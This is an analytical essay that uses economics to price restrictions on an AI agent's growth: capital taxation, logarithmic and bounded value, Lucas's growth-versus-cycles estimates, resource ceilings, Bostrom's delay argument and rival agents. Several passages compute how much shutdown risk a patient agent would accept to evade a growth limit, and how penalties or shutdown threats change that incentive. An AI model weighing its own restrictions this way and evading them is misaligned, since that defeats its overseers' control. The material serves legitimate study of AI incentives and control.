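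Skills don't fit neatly into either kind. Suppose an agent learns one skill every ten days, and each raises its pay by $1 a day for good. After 1,000 days, a ban on learning has cost it about $49,500. This loss grows roughly with the square of time, faster than an additive loss, but it stays finite for any discount factor below 1. If the agent also learns faster in proportion to the skills it already has, its skills grow exponentially and the loss compounds. Which case better describes a given AI system is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between skills. Learning to use one supplier's order form probably doesn't help an agent learn much else, but learning to program might.

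### A small tax that compounds

A constant tax on capital income is a compounding restriction that economists have studied in great detail. Banks and Diamond, in *The Base for Direct Taxation*, compare it with a tax on wages. A 30% tax on wages puts the same 30% wedge between what people earn and what they can consume, whatever the year. A 30% tax on capital income reduces each year's return a little, and the effect compounds for as long as people save.

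If savings earn 5% a year and the government takes 30% of that, the saver's money grows by 3.5% a year. After T years, the saver has (1.035/1.05)ᵀ of what they would have had without the tax. The inverse of that fraction is the implied mark-up on consumption, meaning how much more the saver must put aside today to buy the same thing in T years.

| Years of saving | Share of the untaxed total kept | Implied mark-up |
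|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| 50 | 48.7% | 105% |
| 100 | 23.7% | 322% |

In models published by Kenneth Judd in 1985 and Christophe Chamley in 1986, the best tax on capital is zero once the economy has settled into a steady state. Many economists took this Chamley-Judd result as advice for the long run. In 1999, Judd added an intuitive argument based on the mark-up. A permanent tax on capital is equivalent to a tax on consumption that rises without limit, whereas standard principles favour spreading distortions evenly over time. Jacobs and Rusu (2018), in *Why is the Long-Run Tax on Capital Income Zero?*, object that this reasoning works only if demand for consumption at each date depends on its own price alone, which requires strong assumptions about preferences.

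Straub and Werning (2020) go further in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* and prove that the zero tax does not follow even from the original models. In Judd's model, capitalists live off their savings, workers spend everything they earn, and the government taxes capital to support the workers. The best long-run tax depends on the capitalists' intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily they move spending between dates when returns change. If it is below 1, the prospect of higher taxes later makes capitalists save more now to protect their future spending. This extra capital raises wages and tax revenue for a long time, so the government does best with a tax that keeps rising towards a positive level. If the elasticity is above 1, the best tax does fall to zero, but it may take centuries to drop below 1% of wealth. Straub and Werning note that economists consider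 values below 1 the most plausible.

Chamley's model has identical households and an upper limit on the tax rate. Straub and Werning show that keeping the tax at that limit forever can be the best policy if the elasticity is below 1 and government debt is high enough, even when the government could pay its debts without doing so. Chamley had thought this outcome "absurd". Straub and Werning trace the mistake to the earlier proofs' assumption that the value of extra resources to the government settles down over time relative to their value to households. This comes close to assuming that the long-run tax is zero.

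Straub and Werning also deny that the ever-rising mark-up is enough by itself to show that the tax must end. Keeping the tax for longer distorts saving more, but it also takes more from the wealth people held at the start. The tax would have to end eventually if the distortion per extra unit of revenue grew without limit. For a simple production technology and an elasticity below 1, they prove that this distortion stays finite however long the tax lasts, even though the mark-up can go to infinity.

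In *More on the Optimal Taxation of Capital* (2016), Chari, Nicolini and Teles accept the finding but attribute it to the government's wish to confiscate existing wealth when it has no better tool for doing so. If it can also tax consumption, it can confiscate that wealth with one period of high consumption tax, and the best long-run tax on capital is zero again. In *Optimal capital taxation revisited* (2020), they argue that, under standard preferences and with a full set of taxes, a government that keeps its promises about the value of existing wealth should not tax capital. Banks and Diamond think the Chamley-Judd result is a poor basis for policy, partly because people face uncertain earnings and can disguise wages as capital income. They still consider the growing wedge a problem and a possible reason to tax retirement savings more lightly.

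None of these economists disputes the arithmetic in the table. A saver who leaves everything invested for a century loses 76% of the total to the tax, whether or not the tax is a good idea. The restricted agent's loss is one factor in deciding whether to impose a restriction, and it isn't decisive even when it compounds without limit.

By Straub and Werning's argument, announcing a limit on future growth may also have the side effect of making an agent accumulate faster now. This can happen only if each further unit of resources is worth much less to the agent than the one before. An agent with linear value would save less instead, because the limit lowers the return on waiting.

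### Two common errors

The easier mistake is to treat a storable gain as additive, because short tests can't reveal the difference. At a return of 1% per step, a gain of one unit per step comes to 10.46 units after ten steps if the agent reinvests, and 10 if it doesn't. Few experiments could detect a gap of under 5%. Someone who measured the gain over ten steps and multiplied by a hundred would predict a loss of about 1,000 after 1,000 steps, but the actual loss would be 2.1 million. Tests that block reinvestment, for example by giving the agent a single vending machine, hide the difference however long they run. A better test would give the agent extra money early on and measure how much this adds to its final balance. If $100 on the first day adds about $100, the gain is additive in that setting.

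A limit on resources does not necessarily compound. In Robert Solow's standard model of economic growth, from 1956, extra capital becomes less and less productive, and long-run growth comes entirely from technical progress. If capital earns a third of national income, as is usually assumed, halving the saving rate eventually lowers output by about 29%, and the gap then stops widening. In the simplest version of Rebelo's model, extra capital stays equally productive, so halving the saving rate halves growth. If growth falls from 4% to 2%, output is 86% lower after a century, and the gap is still widening.

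Economists have struggled to tell which kind of model fits real countries. Romer (1990) recalls claiming that faster accumulation of capital could lead to faster growth. Early models in which a higher rate of investment raises growth permanently gave this claim some support, but the main evidence was that countries that invest more tend to grow faster. Yet in the model Romer then presents, a higher rate of investment has no long-run effect on growth. The correlation doesn't show which kind of model is right, because a country moving to a higher level of output also grows faster for a while. Similarly, if an AI agent grows quickly after someone lifts a limit on its resources, its gains may have started to compound, or it may just be catching up to a new level.

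## How diminishing returns change the answer

In Solow's model, each further unit of capital produces less than the one before. An agent's values can also have diminishing returns, so that its resources keep growing but each further unit benefits it less. A shopkeeper with no savings can pay several months' rent with an extra $10,000, while one with $10 million would barely notice it. In the calculations so far, twice as much money has counted as exactly twice as good. The loss of 39,800 under rule B and the infinite loss at slightly higher patience both depend on that assumption.

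### Logarithmic value

A common way to model diminishing returns is to set the agent's value equal to the natural logarithm of its resources. Each doubling of resources then adds about 0.69 to that value, whether the agent goes from one unit to two or from one million to two million.

As before, let the agent start with one unit, and let its resources grow by a factor G at each step. After t steps it has Gᵗ, and the logarithm of Gᵗ is t × ln G. Exponential growth in resources therefore gives the agent a reward that rises in a straight line, with a total value of

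ln G × (γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …).

Call the sum in brackets X. Subtracting γX from X leaves γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is γ/(1 − γ), so X = γ/(1 − γ)². If a restriction slows growth from G to H, it costs the agent

γ ln(G/H) / (1 − γ)².

With diminishing returns, the formula for the loss from restricting compounding gains divides by 1 − γ twice, rather than once as for an additive loss. Making the effective horizon ten times as long therefore makes this loss roughly a hundred times as large, compared with ten times for an additive loss. The loss still stays finite for every discount factor below 1, however fast the growth.

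For rule B, which forbids growth of 0.5% per step, the formula gives a loss of 49 at γ = 0.99. This can't be compared directly with the linear agent's loss of 98, because the two are in different units. The relative cost doesn't solve the problem, because the zero on a logarithmic scale is arbitrary. Counting the same money in cents instead of dollars would change every total, and therefore the relative cost. The permanent multiple works for any shape of value. It is the number by which the restricted agent's resources would have to be multiplied, at every step, to make it as well off as it would be without the restriction.

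Multiplying resources by m adds ln m to the reward at each step, which is worth ln m/(1 − γ) in total. Setting this equal to the loss gives

m = (G/H)^(γ/(1 − γ)).

The exponent is the effective horizon minus one, so the agent needs about as large a boost as one effective horizon of growth would have given it. To make up for rule B, its reward would have to be permanently multiplied by about 1.6 at γ = 0.99 and 146 at γ = 0.999. For rule A, which halves the agent's reward, the multiple is 2 at every level of patience. Rule B becomes the worse of the two once the horizon passes 140 steps, compared with 101 for an agent with linear value. Logarithmic value removes the infinity, but a very patient agent still has a strong reason to escape a limit on growth.

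A 1% risk of being stopped at every step lowers the combined factor for the agent with γ = 0.999 to about 0.989, which reduces the multiple from 146 to 1.57.

Diminishing returns also shrink fixed losses, and can shrink them even more for a growing agent. Suppose an agent starts with 1 unit of resources, which grows by 0.5% per step, and a rule withholds an extra 0.01 units each step that the agent could not have reinvested. If value is linear in resources, the total loss is 0.01 times the number of steps, so it rises without limit. With logarithmic value, the total loss never exceeds about 2, because the missing 0.01 becomes a smaller fraction of the agent's resources, which reach 147 units after 1,000 steps. The rule also matters less to this agent the more patient it is, since the permanent multiple of resources that would make up for the rule falls from 1.0096 at γ = 0.9 to 1.0017 at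 γ = 0.999.

### Stronger and weaker curvature

The logarithm is one member of a family that economists call constant relative risk aversion. In this family, the value of W units is

W^(1 − σ) / (1 − σ),

where σ (sigma) measures how quickly extra resources lose their worth. When the agent's resources double, a further unit becomes worth 2^σ times less. With σ = 0 value is linear, and σ = 1 stands for the logarithm. With σ = 2, a doubling cuts the worth of a further unit to a quarter. The inverse, 1/σ, is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution from the dispute over capital taxes.

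With growth at a factor G, each term in the agent's total is γG^(1 − σ) times the one before, so the total is finite if

γG^(1 − σ) < 1.

If σ is below 1, growth still offsets some of the discounting, but less than it does for a linear agent. At σ = 0.5, growth of 0.5% has about the same effect as growth of 0.25% would for a linear agent, so the sum diverges at a horizon of about 400 steps instead of 201.

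If σ is above 1, the exponent is negative, so growth makes the terms shrink faster. When σ = 2, for example, W units are worth −1/W, so one unit is worth −1, two are worth −0.5, and a million are worth −0.000001. Growth moves this value closer to zero but never past it, so an agent that starts with one unit can never gain more than 1 per step from growing. The loss from a ban on growth is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is finite and rises no faster than the horizon.

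The table gives the permanent multiple for rule B.

| How the agent values resources | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (σ = 0) | 1.05 | 1.98 | no finite multiple |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.76 | no finite multiple |
| Logarithmic (σ = 1) | 1.05 | 1.64 | 146 |
| σ = 2 | 1.04 | 1.49 | 5.97 |
| σ = 5 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 2.13 |

The shape of an agent's utility function makes almost no difference over a horizon of ten steps, because resources hardly change in that time. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, one agent would accept the restriction in exchange for slightly more than double its resources, while another would not accept it for any multiple.

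Strong curvature makes decline much worse. Suppose σ = 2 and γ = 0.99, and a rule causes the agent's resources to shrink by 1.5% per step. Each term in the discounted sum is then 0.99/0.985 times the one before it. This ratio is above 1, so the loss is infinite. Under the same rule, a linear agent that would otherwise have stayed at one unit can lose at most 100. An agent with sharply diminishing returns may therefore tolerate a limit on growth but go to great lengths to escape a rule that slowly shrinks its resources.

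### Value with an upper limit

Some value functions have both a floor and an upper limit, such as W/(W + 1), where W is the agent's resources. This function gives 0 for no resources, 0.5 for one unit and 0.9 for nine units, and it never reaches 1. An agent that starts with one unit already gets half the maximum value per step. Growth can add at most 0.5 per step, so a ban on growth reduces the agent's total discounted value by at most 0.5/(1 − γ), which is the formula for an additive loss of 0.5 per step.

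How close the loss comes to that maximum depends on the horizon. These are the figures for rule B:

| Discount factor | Loss | Maximum possible loss | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 5 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 11.2 | 50 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 388 | 500 | 44% |
| 0.9999 | 4,864 | 5,000 | 49% |

Between the first two rows, the horizon grows tenfold and the loss grows a hundredfold, as with a logarithm. The loss grows only about 12-fold between the last two rows, because with a horizon that long, most of the steps that matter to the agent come after it has nearly everything it can use.

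The relative loss levels off at 50%, as it does under rule A. If being shut down is as bad for the agent as having no resources, it would never accept more than a 50% risk of shutdown to escape the ban. A linear agent would accept almost any risk once its horizon approached 201 steps.

This protection depends on the agent being able to get near the upper limit soon. Suppose instead that the value of W units is W/(W + 1,000,000), so the agent needs a million units to reach half the maximum value, which takes about 2,770 steps at growth of 0.5% per step. With γ = 0.999, the agent's total value is about 67 if it can grow and 0.001 if it can't, so it would accept a 99.99% risk of shutdown to escape the ban. Although its value has an upper limit, the agent behaves almost exactly like one with linear value over most of the relevant range.

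*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses the same family of functions to ask how much extinction risk humanity should accept in return for growth. In the simplest version, using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance per year of ending human life. Jones made up the risk figures for illustration. Using the AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because ten is the ratio of 10% to 1%. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

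With logarithmic value, the worth of a year of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold to reach that point. This takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With σ = 2, a 57% rise in consumption is enough, and the total risk of extinction is 4%, or 2% with σ = 3. Because value has an upper limit when σ is above 1, even infinite consumption would justify only a modest risk.

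Jones's result also depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the best choice is not to start at all, even with logarithmic value. If AI also helps people live longer, much larger risks can be acceptable, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

### What economists found when they priced growth

In his 1987 book *Models of Business Cycles*, Robert Lucas made the best-known attempt to compare a loss of level with a loss of growth. He asked how much people should be willing to pay to get rid of booms and recessions, and how much for slightly faster growth.

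Barlevy (2005), in *The cost of business cycles and the benefits of stabilization*, sets out the method. Lucas took a single consumer to represent everyone in the United States. The consumer's spending follows a steadily rising trend, but in any year it may land a few percent above or below, independently of the year before. Lucas then asked by what percentage spending would have to rise in every year to make this bumpy path as good as the smooth one. That percentage is the permanent multiple minus one. For the family of values above, it comes to approximately

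½ × σ × (the variance of spending around its trend).

Lucas used logarithmic value, a discount factor of 0.95 per year and a standard deviation of 1.3%, the figure for the United States after the Second World War. Half of 0.013 squared is 0.00008, so the cost of business cycles was 0.008% of consumption. Lucas doubted that a fuller calculation would raise it above 0.1%.

Lucas estimated that an extra percentage point of growth was worth about 20% more consumption every year. The formula for logarithmic value gives the same answer. With γ = 0.95, the exponent is 19 and (1.03/1.02)¹⁹ is 1.20, so a consumer whose growth falls from 3% to 2% needs 20% more consumption every year to make up for it. By this estimate, one point of growth was worth more than 2,000 times as much as eliminating all recessions and booms. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) quotes Lucas's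 conclusion that instability was "a minor problem" compared with modestly slower growth.

The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula for business cycles. Fluctuations reduce value by the same small share every year, as rule A does, so a more patient consumer would give up the same percentage to eliminate them. But the corresponding percentage for growth rises from 20% to 163% when γ increases from 0.95 to 0.99.

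Lucas largely stood by the first estimate in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, a 2003 address. He used a longer run of data and measured fluctuations around a straight line, which raised the estimated cost of cycles to 0.05%. He put the commonly used values of σ between 1 and 4, so the logarithm (σ = 1) is at the low end.

The estimated value of growth proved far more sensitive to σ. Cohen (2000), in *A Quantitative Defense of Stabilization Policy*, a Federal Reserve paper, points out that Lucas's formula for it holds only for logarithmic value. By that formula, raising growth from 3% to 4% is worth 17% of consumption, but if σ is 5, it is worth only about 4.5%. Córdoba and Verdier (2005), in *On the Welfare Gains of Growth and Welfare Costs of Inequality*, start from average growth of 2.1% and find that one percentage point of growth is worth between 1.3% and 17%, depending on σ, and 8.5% when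 σ is 5. They note that most empirical work puts the intertemporal elasticity below 1, which means σ is above 1.

Growth delivers its benefits to a consumer who is already richer, so the higher σ is, the less those later gains count. Higher σ also makes fluctuations more painful, so Córdoba and Verdier can make growth worth less than ending business cycles by raising σ far enough. Nobody seems to think real people have a σ that high, but the result shows that the ranking depends on σ as well as on arithmetic.

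Putting σ and patience together, these are the permanent increases in consumption that would make up for a fall in growth from 3% to 2%:

| | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 20% | 163% |
| σ = 5 | 6.3% | 9.0% |

The longer horizon multiplies the loss by eight for the consumer with logarithmic value, but by less than one and a half for the other. Whether a limit on growth is overwhelming therefore depends at least as much on the shape of an agent's value function as on its patience.

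### Losses of level that turn out to be losses of growth

Several critics, including Cohen, also thought that Lucas had greatly underestimated the harm from fluctuations. In Cohen's version, stabilisation raises consumption in bad years without lowering it in good ones, so average consumption rises. At σ = 5, that is worth about 1% of consumption, 25 times the value that Lucas's method gives for removing all fluctuations. A percentage point of growth is then worth less than five times as much as stabilisation, instead of about 400 times.

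Much also depends on how long each setback lasts. Barlevy's survey covers studies in which recessions do lasting harm to some households' earnings. The estimated loss for households with no savings is between 4% and 7% of lifetime consumption, and one study in which the harm is permanent puts the loss at 7.5% for the population as a whole. The survey also describes how Fernando Alvarez and Urban Jermann inferred people's attitudes from the prices of shares and other assets instead of assuming a value function. They found that people would give up at most 0.3% of consumption to remove business cycles but much more to avoid changes in the trend rate of growth. This is some evidence that Lucas ranked the two correctly, even if the exact numbers depend on σ.

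The objection most relevant to restrictions is that fluctuations may themselves slow growth. Barlevy (2003), in *The Cost of Business Cycles under Endogenous Growth*, argues that investment has diminishing returns, partly because firms can't take on too many projects at once. An economy that invests heavily in booms and very little in recessions therefore grows more slowly than one that invests the same total at a steady pace. By the estimate in the later survey, steady investment would raise growth from 2% to about 2.35% a year, so fluctuations cost 7.5% to 8% of consumption. On this view, nearly all of that cost is a loss of growth, whereas Lucas had classified the whole cost as a loss of level.

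Barlevy's main estimate uses logarithmic value, so Cohen's point applies to it too. With γ = 0.95, raising growth from 2% to 2.35% is worth 6.7% of consumption at σ = 1 and about 2.4% at σ = 5. But Barlevy reports that the cost rises under different preferences that better fit the actual swings in investment.

Economists still disagree about the total cost. Acabbi, Alati and Mazzone (2026), in *The Collapse of Human Capital Ladders in Recessions*, put it at 4% on average. Using Italian data, they find that workers learn more at more productive firms, and that people who change jobs in a recession tend to end up at less productive ones. In their model, worse matches and lost skills account for 35% of the output lost in the three years after a shock. But the model in *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026) gives 0.05%, the same as Lucas's 2003 figure.

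The same problem can arise with restrictions on an agent. If a rule interrupts its work at random, and the interruptions also spoil its learning or make its investment uneven, the loss compounds. Counting only the lost hours would then understate the loss.

### When the agent has to pay for growth

Lucas compares two paths that start from the same level of consumption, so his consumer gives up nothing to get faster growth. Barlevy (2003) contrasts this with models in which people must invest more, and so consume less at first, to get faster growth. In studies of such models, the estimated welfare effect is at most 0.5% of consumption, because people had already balanced present and future consumption roughly as they wanted.

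This matters for any agent that can spend what a rule forbids it to reinvest. Consider an agent with logarithmic value and γ = 0.95 that values only what it spends. Without a rule, it would reinvest enough to grow by 3% a year. A rule limits its growth to 2%, so it spends the difference, which raises its first-year spending by 18%. The permanent multiple is then only 1.016, compared with 1.20 without the extra spending. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, the multiple is 1.34 instead of 2.63.

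The shopkeeper who had to put half the profits in a drawer got no such relief. An agent scored on its final balance wouldn't either, because it has nothing to spend the money on in the meantime.

### Which goals have which shape

These calculations depend on how an agent values resources such as money and computing power, which can differ from how it values the thing it ultimately wants. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If the AI can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate, its value is linear in resources, and the loss from a limit on growth can be overwhelming. If steel becomes scarce as the AI buys more, each extra dollar makes fewer paperclips, so the AI has diminishing returns to money even though it values every paperclip equally.

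Goals that involve precision can be logarithmic in computing power. An agent that estimates a quantity by random sampling needs about 100 times as many samples for each further correct digit. If it values each correct digit equally, each hundredfold increase in computing power is worth the same to it.

If an agent values only finishing a single task, its value function has a single jump at the amount of resources the task requires. Resources below that amount are worth nothing, and resources above it add nothing. An agent that already has enough loses nothing from a ban on growth. If the task takes ten units and the agent has one, it needs 462 steps of 0.5% growth to reach ten, and under a ban it can never finish the task. Success after 462 steps is worth only 1% as much as success today at γ = 0.99, and 63% as much at γ = 0.999. However patient the agent is, its loss from the ban can't exceed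 the value of the one task, so a fixed penalty larger than that value is always enough to deter it from breaking the ban.

A goal of making an outcome as probable as possible also has an upper limit, because no probability exceeds 1. An agent that has reached 99.9% can gain at most 0.1 percentage points more, and a very small penalty outweighs that. Without any penalty, it may still want more resources. A comment on Forethought's newsletter describes an AI that has finished its task and then uses up the world's resources to be surer that it measured the result correctly. If an agent's chance of success starts at one in a million and rises in proportion to its resources, its returns are close to linear for most of the way to certainty.

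How a developer words a goal can change how its value grows. The value of "finish this report" has an upper limit, while the value of "finish as many reports as possible" grows linearly as long as there are more reports to write. Forethought proposes training AI systems to have diminishing returns to resources whatever their goals turn out to be. A later section discusses this proposal and other ways of choosing goals.

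## Ceilings on growth, delay and rivals

An agent's resources usually stop growing at some point, even if it values every unit equally. For example, a shop runs out of customers, or a program runs out of computers. A ceiling like this makes a limit on the speed of growth much less serious for a very patient agent, unless rivals are growing toward the same ceiling.

### The same ceiling, reached later

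Suppose an agent with linear value starts with 1 unit of resources and can never hold more than 1,000. Without restrictions it grows by 10% per step and reaches the ceiling after 73 steps. A rule that slows its growth to 5% delays its arrival to step 142. If the climb takes n steps, the agent's total value is

[1 − (γG)ⁿ] / (1 − γG) + 1,000γⁿ / (1 − γ).

The first part is the value while the agent grows to the ceiling, and the second is the value of everything after that. For the restricted agent, H replaces G. The table compares this rule with another that leaves growth at 10% but halves the ceiling to 500.

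| Discount factor | Cost of slower growth | Relative cost of slower growth | Relative cost of halved ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 38 | 68% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 870 | 87% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 23,500 | 44% | 46% |
| 0.999 | 53,800 | 6% | 49.6% |
| 0.9999 | 58,600 | 0.6% | 49.96% |

The relative loss from slower growth peaks at about 87% near γ = 0.95 and then falls. At γ = 0.5 the agent looks about two steps ahead, and neither growth rate achieves much in two steps. Near 0.95, growth of 10% outpaces the agent's discounting while growth of 5% just fails to, so only the unrestricted agent gives much weight to rewards near the ceiling. At 0.9999 the effective horizon is 10,000 steps, and the agent spends nearly all of them at the ceiling with or without the rule, because the rule delays its arrival there by only 69 steps.

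The absolute cost never falls, but it levels off at about 59,100, the amount the agent gets from 59 steps at the ceiling. The number of steps is less than 69 because the slower agent collects more during its longer climb. A fixed penalty of 60,000 is therefore enough to deter this agent from evading the speed limit, however patient it is, whereas no fixed penalty was enough when growth had no limit.

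Under the lower ceiling, the agent loses 500 units at every step once it has finished growing, so its absolute loss keeps rising with the horizon. The lower ceiling and the slower growth cause equal losses at a horizon of about 93 steps. At longer horizons the lower ceiling causes the larger loss, and the difference is large for the most patient agents. With γ = 0.9999, the agent would accept a one-time shutdown risk of almost 50% to escape the lower ceiling, but only 0.6% to escape the slower growth.

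A much higher ceiling doesn't change this ranking. If the agent could reach one million units instead of 1,000, both climbs would take about twice as long, and the delay would grow from 69 steps to 139. An agent with logarithmic value ranks the rules the same way. As it becomes more patient, the permanent multiple needed to make up for the lower ceiling approaches 2, and the multiple needed to make up for slower growth approaches 1.

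### When slower growth is more than a delay

Under a rule that stops growth altogether, the agent never reaches the ceiling, so the rule is more than a delay. If the agent has to stay at 1 unit when it could have had 1,000, the relative cost approaches 99.9% as patience increases. Rule B, which forbade growth of 0.5% per step, was such a rule. Without a ceiling, it cost an agent with γ = 0.995 about 39,800. With a ceiling of 1,000 units the cost is about 1,350, and with a ceiling of one million it is about 2,660. A ceiling also makes the cost finite at slightly higher patience, where it was infinite before, but the rule remains severe.

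The loss also depends on when the process ends. Suppose the agent doesn't discount, but everything ends at step 100. Growing at 5% instead of 10% then reduces its total by 93%, because the slower agent never gets near the ceiling. If the end comes at step 10,000, the slower growth reduces the total by 0.6%.

If an agent with γ = 0.9999 also faces a 1% chance per step of being stopped, its combined discount factor is about 0.99. The absolute loss from slower growth falls from 58,600 to about 23,300, but the relative loss rises from 0.6% to 44%, because the agent can no longer count on a long stay at the ceiling. It would then accept a 44% risk of immediate shutdown to escape the restriction. A developer who keeps a patient agent under constant threat of shutdown may therefore make it more willing to gamble on evading a limit on its growth.

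### Delay on the scale of the universe

The largest ceiling anyone has tried to estimate is the amount of matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying that use. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom uses estimates that a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human mind needs about 10¹⁷ operations per second. These figures imply that the supercluster could support 10³⁸ human lives per century, so each second of delay loses roughly 10²⁹ potential lives. If only biological humans count, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

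Although delay wastes potential well-being, Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes at most about 1% of the total. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

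How much delay an agent should accept to reduce risk depends on its patience. For an agent with a long effective horizon, a delay of 1% of that horizon reduces the value of reaching the end state by about 1%. Accepting ten million years of delay to reduce risk by one percentage point therefore implies a horizon of a billion years, or an annual discount factor of 0.999999999. With γ = 0.99 per year, the same reduction in risk justifies only one year of delay. Bostrom says the argument can still hold with some discounting of the future, but at ordinary rates it doesn't justify delays of millions of years.

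The ceiling also shrinks while an agent waits, a loss that Bostrom's figures leave out. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move beyond the reach of even light sent from Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that a signal sent now could still reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that about three of these become unreachable every year.

| Length of delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
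|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 in our Local Group |

Each year of delay loses three galaxies, which is huge in absolute terms but only about one part in five billion of the reachable volume. Ord argues that for most purposes the relative loss is what matters. A year's wait would therefore be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a successful launch by even one part in five billion. These estimates assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, though Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model.

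The same paper gives an example of a speed limit that is effectively a limit on final size. Spacecraft that travel at 10% of the speed of light can reach only a tenth as far as light can, and volume depends on the cube of distance, so they can reach only a thousandth as much matter. A patient civilisation would lose 0.02% from a rule that made it wait a million years before setting out, and 99.9% from a rule that kept its ships to a tenth of the speed of light. To judge the loss from a rule, it is therefore better to ask whether the rule changes how much the agent ends up with than whether it mentions speed.

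### Later replies to the argument about delay

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses this argument against people who want to develop AI as fast as possible. It argues that even if we lose a galaxy for each year of delay, we could lose the whole cosmos through extinction. It recommends slow development until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. On Ord's figures, a delay of 50,000 years would lose 0.001% of the reachable universe.

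The strongest case for speed rests on the interests of people alive now. Bostrom's 2003 paper made an exception for "person-affecting" views, on which what matters is how things go for people who exist now or will exist anyway. Someone who dies of old age before the technology arrives gets nothing from it. If 1% of living people die each year, a year's delay means that 1% of them miss the benefit, so for them it is about as bad as one extra percentage point of extinction risk.

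Bostrom (2026) works this case out in detail for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. According to a note at the top of the online version, Bostrom left the impersonal question of minimising existential risk for future work. The paper therefore does not retract the 2003 argument, and differs from it mainly in whose future it counts.

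Not everyone alive now accepts the trade. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström writes that at 58 he worries about AI killing him before he turns 65, and he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Whether accelerating or waiting looks better depends heavily on how large the risk is and how quickly waiting reduces it.

Actual proposals to slow AI down involve much shorter delays. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the shorter wait in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because companies continue their research in the meantime with the best model already in use,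 which is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that this rule would not provide that much time.

Ord estimates that a four-month delay would lose about one galaxy out of 20 billion. A company may instead care about those months because it has competitors. Anthropic has committed itself to a 14-day wait, and it could lose part of its lead if its competitors make no such commitment.

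### When rivals don't wait

So far the agent has not had to share its ceiling. Now suppose two agents start with 1 unit each and share a total of 1,000, and each keeps whatever it has claimed when the total runs out. If both grow by 10% per step, they end with 500 each. If a rule slows one of them to 5%, the total runs out after about 72 steps, and the slower agent has about 34 units. It has permanently lost 93% of what it would have had without the rule, whereas a very patient agent with its own ceiling lost less than 1% under the same rule.

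The size of the gap in growth rates also matters. If the restricted agent grows by 9.5% while its rival grows by 10%, it still ends with about 42% of the total, because a nearby ceiling leaves little time for the small difference to compound.

Without a ceiling on growth, even a small difference in growth rates eventually leaves the slower agent with a negligible share of resources. If two agents start with equal shares and one grows 0.5% faster per step, the other's share falls from 50% to 38% after 100 steps, 8% after 500 and 0.7% after 1,000. A one-off loss has a much smaller effect. If one agent gives up 10% of its resources at the start but then grows as fast as the other, its share falls to 47% and stays there.

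If the agent's reward at each step is its share, the relative cost of the 0.5% gap is 2% at γ = 0.9, 22% at 0.99, 78% at 0.999 and 97% at 0.9999. Unlike the relative cost of reaching a private ceiling late, it doesn't fall again as γ gets closer to 1. But the absolute cost can't exceed half a unit per step, because a share has an upper limit.

### Who ends up with the capital

Differences in patience can produce this kind of gap without any restriction. In a 1928 paper on saving, Frank Ramsey conjectured that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In a steady state where nobody can borrow, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

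The mechanism depends on diminishing returns to capital. Suppose the most patient household is willing to keep its savings at a return of 2% a year, and everyone else needs 3%. While capital earns more than 2%, the patient household keeps saving, which pushes the return down. Once the return is below 3%, the others start to spend their savings. The economy settles at 2%, where only the most patient household wants to own capital. If a rule then capped that household's savings at a low enough level, the return would rise again and the next most patient household would own the rest of the capital.

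Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove a stronger version of the conjecture. If time runs continuously, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time, whatever the starting distribution. The result is less reliable when time moves in discrete steps. Mitra and Sorger cite examples in which the economy cycles or behaves chaotically, and one in which even the most patient household keeps running out of capital. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add newcomers who arrive with no wealth, and in their model less patient people sometimes keep some of the capital. The conjecture is therefore best read as a strong tendency in simple economies.

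Patience is also not the only thing that decides who survives in a market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, study traders who bet on uncertain events, and give each trader a survival index:

ln γ − (the error in the trader's beliefs).

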